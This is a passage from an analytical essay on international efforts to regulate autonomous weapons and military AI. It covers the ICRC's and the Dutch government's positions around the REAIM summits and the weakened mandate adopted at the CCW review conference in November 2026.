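The formula is nearly circular because it forbids the use of weapons that are already unlawful to use. The ICRC mainly complained that the formula gave no guidance on which weapons these were. It also did not address the ethical concerns about targeting people, arguably left out weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances, and covered use but not development. The group had dropped a requirement, supported by most delegations, that systems be predictable and explainable. The ICRC credited the group with identifying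 useful limits, such as those on targets, duration and area, but wanted more detail.

The ICRC was discussing a proposed prohibition here, not the Call to Action, and it mentioned REAIM favourably in the same statement. A critic could apply similar reasoning to the Call, which contains even less legal detail, but the ICRC did not, and the Call was never meant to define which weapons are lawful.

### Why other military AI gets a different answer

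The summit covered all military AI, but the ICRC does not ask for a treaty on all of it. In a July 2023 interview published by the ICRC (2023), its director general, Robert Mardini, called for a "human-centred approach" with guard rails to strengthen existing protections. He said human control and judgement must be part of any decision that affects human life or dignity.

In Swissinfo's *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’* (2024), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds distinguished autonomous weapons from software that only recommends targets. She said that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to any technology, so in that sense there is no gap in the law. But autonomous weapons still need specific rules to clarify how IHL prohibits some and constrains others, and to address ethical and security concerns. When software only recommends targets, a commander still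 chooses what to attack, and lawyers can ask whether relying on the recommendation was reasonable. Hinds thought that some of these systems could even help protect civilians, for example by supplying information about a city's infrastructure.

The ICRC doesn't regard such software as safe. Its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, warned the UN Security Council that the speed of these systems could lead people to approve recommendations without real thought. She asked for a binding instrument for autonomous weapons, but for military AI she asked for a human-centred approach, with structured discussions at the UN. Human Rights Watch went further in 2026 by calling for a moratorium.

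A broad summit like REAIM suited the ICRC's second request quite well, because governments could discuss software, training and oversight together. It could not fulfil the first request without recommending treaty negotiations. This helps explain how the ICRC could welcome the summit without lowering its demands.

The ICRC also did not join the campaigners in publicly criticising Israel's reported use of Lavender. Hinds said the ICRC generally raises specific cases in confidential talks with the parties to a conflict.

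### The appeals with the UN Secretary-General

On 5 October 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric (2023) jointly called on states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. They called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". They also argued that without a specific agreement, states could disagree about how the general rules of IHL apply.

In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, her address to informal consultations at the UN on 12 May 2025, Spoljaric (2025) considered the Geneva experts' draft a promising basis for negotiations. She warned that time for effective regulation was running out and encouraged states to look for a way forward in the UN, the CCW "and in other settings".

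In 2026 the ICRC focused on the CCW's review conference that November. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol, and pointed to the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons, which states had adopted before the weapons came into wide use. In their joint appeal of 25 August, Guterres and Spoljaric said the world was "dangerously close" to crossing the moral line and asked for negotiations to begin immediately. By then, the original deadline for finishing them could no longer be met.

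The ICRC was also willing to start from an incomplete text. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the Geneva draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. But the draft lacked a ban on targeting people, one of the ICRC's two prohibitions, and the drafters had removed a clause limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed wording for both and insisted that any final treaty include them.

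After the conference failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate, the ICRC (2026) repeated its call for binding rules. Four days later, on 24 November, Spoljaric (2026, *ICRC president*) argued for human control over weapons at the UN Security Council.

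## How the Dutch government answered, and what later events show

On 20 February 2023, Hammelburg, a Dutch member of parliament for the liberal party D66, asked why the ministers had not sought a summit outcome that committed states to a ban on fully autonomous weapons and to strong regulation of AI in the defence industry. The campaigners were asking much the same thing, so ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren's reply of 11 April also serves as an answer to them.

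### The ministers' case

In their answers to Hammelburg, the ministers said they had deliberately chosen a broad approach. They wanted to move military AI up the political agenda and improve understanding of it, which they expected to contribute to stronger regulation over time. They added that many countries had now committed to a process, including the United States and China, the most important investors.

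The ministers considered the Call compatible with a ban on some autonomous weapons, and they would keep pursuing such a ban in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. They saw only limited support for negotiating elsewhere. All the major military powers belonged to the CCW, and the ministers strongly doubted that a treaty without them could be effective.

Hoekstra had explained this thinking before the summit, in a Tweede Kamer committee debate on 5 October 2022. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party and Salima Belhaj of D66 asked him to put autonomous weapons on the summit's agenda and use it to work towards a treaty. He was open to the idea but warned that the summit would come nowhere near solving the problem. He said a ban made sense only if almost every country accepted it and if compliance could be verified in practice.

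He also faced pressure from the other side. Valstar, of the conservative-liberal VVD, wanted the government to take only positions in the CCW that had broad support within NATO. Boswijk, a Christian Democrat, feared that a treaty would leave the Netherlands exposed if an adversary withdrew from it.

Officials were blunter in *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), a Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs note written on 21 April to get the minister's approval for a letter to parliament. According to the note, binding agreements on autonomous weapons, or on other military AI, only make sense if enough countries support them. The note lists this among the letter's points, but the published letter of 23 June leaves it out.

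That letter, also published by the Tweede Kamer, makes a more formal argument: the summit covered far more than the Geneva group's mandate, so it offered no alternative platform for formal talks or decisions on autonomous weapons. The ministers said broad dialogue was essential for eventually reaching effective international regulation.

Hoekstra gave a further reason at the summit itself. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, Hoekstra (2023) recalled that in 1995 states had banned blinding laser weapons before anyone deployed them. He said that governments were again in time to act, but that AI was harder to deal with because it is only code and can also do good, whereas the words "blinding laser" describe the harm. In his closing speech, he said that AI was "much more about risk management" than about traditional arms control (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech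 by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*).

This is a good argument against banning military AI, but the campaigners wanted to ban only certain weapons. A treaty can define those weapons by what they do, much as the 1995 protocol did. The ICRC later used the same precedent to argue for a treaty.

The organisers' case is strongest on the likely effects of a tougher text. The United States opposed negotiating a treaty, so it would probably not have endorsed a Call that demanded one. The summit might then have produced another statement by governments that already agreed, like the one 70 states had made at the UN four months earlier. The milder text kept the United States and China in a discussion that also covered intelligence analysis and decision support, which the Geneva group was not set up to handle.

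Hoekstra's closing speech blurred the distinction between the Call and the US Political Declaration. He thanked the United States for having "already responded to our call to action" with its own initiative, and promised it full support. This makes it easier to understand why the campaigners criticised the two texts together.

### How far the Dutch agreed with the campaigners

Three months after the summit, the Netherlands went further in Geneva than the Call had. In his *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva*, delivered on 15 May, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch (2023) said his country "supports a legally binding document" on autonomous weapons. He endorsed the two-tier approach, acknowledged that some states were not ready for a treaty, and asked those that wanted to go further to stay with the group for now.

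The charge that the Netherlands resisted a treaty is therefore wrong about its policy, although the government had not put that policy into the Call. The government and its critics still wanted different treaties.

The Dutch government would ban only weapons that nobody can use in accordance with international law. This is close to the formula the Geneva group adopted later that week, which the ICRC dismissed as adding nothing to existing law. The campaigners and the ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people. When Van Dijk raised this in the 2022 debate, Hoekstra replied that the law of war already distinguishes combatants from non-combatants and that the government should follow it. An autonomous weapon that attacked only enemy soldiers could therefore be acceptable to the Dutch government but not to the campaigners.

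The ministers and the campaigners also described the human role differently. In April 2023 the ministers said their core aim was to preserve "human judgement", while the campaigners demanded "meaningful human control". This was partly a difference in wording, since Ollongren had told the committee in October that meaningful human control was the starting point of the government's position, and In den Bosch spoke in May of "human judgement and control". But there was also a difference in substance, because Human Rights Watch wanted people to be physically able to stop an attack.

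The Dutch government's position conflicts less with the ICRC's than it first appears. The ministers called weapons with autonomous features indispensable, and Ollongren wanted to be sure that a ban would not cover air defences such as the Patriot missile system, but the ICRC's proposals would not ban defences against missiles.

Disagreement remained over whether a summit on all military AI should have addressed autonomous weapons, whether voluntary texts lead to binding law or delay it, and whether a treaty is worth having if the main military powers do not join.

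### Autonomous weapons at a summit on all military AI

The second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, offers some evidence on the first question. South Korea hosted it, with the Netherlands as co-host, and 61 states, not including China, endorsed its non-binding Blueprint for Action.

Unlike the Call, the Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) mentions weapons. It lists "AI-enabled weapons" first among the applications that deserve particular attention, followed by decision support systems for combat. It says appropriate human involvement must include measures relating to "human judgement and control over the use of force". It also names international humanitarian law and refers to the Geneva group's work.

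A summit with a broad agenda could therefore discuss weapons and still attract about as many endorsements as the Call. This weakens the argument that the subject had to be left to the talks in Geneva. But the Blueprint contains no prohibitions and does not propose a treaty, so it does not show that the hosts could have obtained what the campaigners wanted. China's decision not to endorse it does not prove that the wording on weapons was too strong, because China may have objected to something else, such as the passage on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

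REAIM's third text, *Pathways to Action*, from the A Coruña summit of February 2026, again says little about autonomous weapons, mentioning them only when it notes the Geneva group's work. It drops the earlier phrase about control over the use of force. It says that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should suit the context.

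The Dutch government told parliament in a December 2025 letter, published by the Tweede Kamer, that it still treated the two subjects as separate but complementary. That division is reasonable, but the Call could still have urged states to finish their work in Geneva without turning the summit into a rival forum. In their April 2023 answers, the ministers had themselves listed REAIM among their efforts towards international agreements on autonomous weapons, so they saw the summit as relevant to such agreements.

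### Whether voluntary texts lead to law

The hosts did follow up on the Call. The Global Commission completed its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, and Prime Minister Schoof presented it to the UN General Assembly. The A Coruña text highlights the report's emphasis on building responsibility into systems from the design stage, matching governance to risk, and ensuring oversight and accountability throughout a system's life.

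The A Coruña text is also much more practical than the Call. It recommends legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, risk assessments before deployment, audit trails and incident reporting. It also recommends that states consider appointing an official responsible for AI in each relevant department, and that they explore ways of communicating in a crisis. These recommendations partly address the complaint that the Call was vague.

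But they are still voluntary, and fewer of the important states accepted them. Neither the United States nor China joined the A Coruña declaration, although their support had been the hosts' main achievement in 2023. The practical detail may not have been the reason, since governments and their policies had also changed. The ministers had hoped that endorsing the Call would be a lasting commitment to the process, but it was not.

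In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea also proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. States adopted it by a large majority, affirming that international law applies throughout the life of military AI systems and asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In a second resolution in 2025, they called for three days of informal talks in Geneva, for which Human Rights Watch prepared its June 2026 briefing. According to the December 2025 letter, these talks were to explore the Secretary-General's report and help determine the next steps.

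This supports the Dutch claim that the summit would start something larger, but not yet the claim that the process leads to binding rules. The resolutions launched discussions, not treaty negotiations, and the ministers had become more cautious. The same letter said that diverging geopolitical interests limited the prospects for international norms, and that the Netherlands must not fall behind in the competition for military AI.

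The ministers' promise of "stronger regulation" was also somewhat ambiguous. The phrase suggests new law, but their June 2023 letter gave the final aim as international agreements on norms "based on existing international law", which shared standards could satisfy without a treaty.

The campaigners' fear that voluntary texts would take attention away from a treaty has not clearly come true either. In September 2025, 42 states told the Geneva group that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on its draft (Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*, 2025). The women's peace organisation WILPF reports that support for this step rose from over 40 states to over 70 in one week in March 2026. By the middle of the November review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States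 support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

These figures do not all measure the same thing, because a state can favour binding rules without accepting a particular draft as the basis for negotiations. Still, it is hard to see a loss of interest in binding rules. It is impossible to tell whether support would have grown faster without REAIM. The growth is also not evidence that the summits helped, because campaigners, the ICRC and many governments were pressing for a treaty in Geneva throughout this period.

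### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Netherlands had its best chance to show that the CCW could work when In den Bosch chaired the Group of Governmental Experts from 2024 to 2026. The group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in Geneva. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch government welcomed this as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

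The CCW's review conference then had to decide what to do with the result. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations. The Netherlands was not one of them, although it had supported a binding document since 2023.

The most detailed account of the week is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He publishes with Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his judgement of the outcome is not neutral. He describes how a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and how its wording weakened step by step:

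- By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- Overnight on Friday, the majority offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
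- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, even though the convention's full title refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions" on weapons. According to Løvold, the adopted decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

News agencies confirm the main points. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) uses the same verb, gives the 2028 date, and says that states did not commit to binding rules. The Reuters report in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

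The new mandate goes somewhat further than the earlier ones. States had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself, with a deadline. But they could fulfil this mandate with another voluntary text, and any state can still block the result.

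The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, said that the deal showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". He expected the next stage to clarify which weapons international humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate, according to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. That would preserve the two-tier approach, which the mandate no longer mentions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

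Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Sputnik reports that Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch was disappointed that the conference had not produced the urgent action needed for new rules. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

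### A treaty without the military powers

In the 2022 debate, Van Dijk had predicted this difficulty. He warned Hoekstra that a country like Russia could say it had no need for regulation, and asked whether the Netherlands should then take an initiative outside the CCW. Belhaj wanted to start a parallel process with willing countries immediately, arguing that the CCW had already proved ineffective. Hoekstra insisted that the CCW was still the place where states would eventually have to agree.

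The November conference strongly supports the critics on this point. The Dutch approach depended on persuading the military powers, and three and a half years after the ministers defended it, Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". By then, the UN and the ICRC's 2026 deadline for concluding a treaty could no longer be met. The majority made repeated concessions to keep the powers involved and still did not obtain a commitment to binding rules.

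But this shows that the inclusive route is slow and may fail, not that a treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would restrain the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. The treaty would not bind these states unless they joined, and their opposition in Geneva suggests that they would not. In December 2025 the Dutch government still thought that states that develop or use these weapons should be part of any CCW agreement.

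Belhaj, who supported a separate treaty, argued that a group of committed countries could set a standard and then press others to follow it through sanctions and trade agreements, citing cluster munitions as a precedent. Earlier in the debate, Boswijk had cited the INF Treaty, the US–Russian agreement on intermediate-range missiles, as one that collapsed because a party broke it. Both examples are relevant, but neither shows whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would work. Inspectors can recognise a cluster bomb as a physical object, whereas a change of software may turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one.

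The ministers' April 2023 claim that few states would negotiate outside the CCW also needs retesting. About 100 countries now say they want binding rules, but they said so inside the CCW, and some may not be willing to negotiate outside it. Løvold writes that states serious about protecting people will now have to act elsewhere, and Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to consider doing so. It is still unclear how many states would join a treaty that the main military powers reject.
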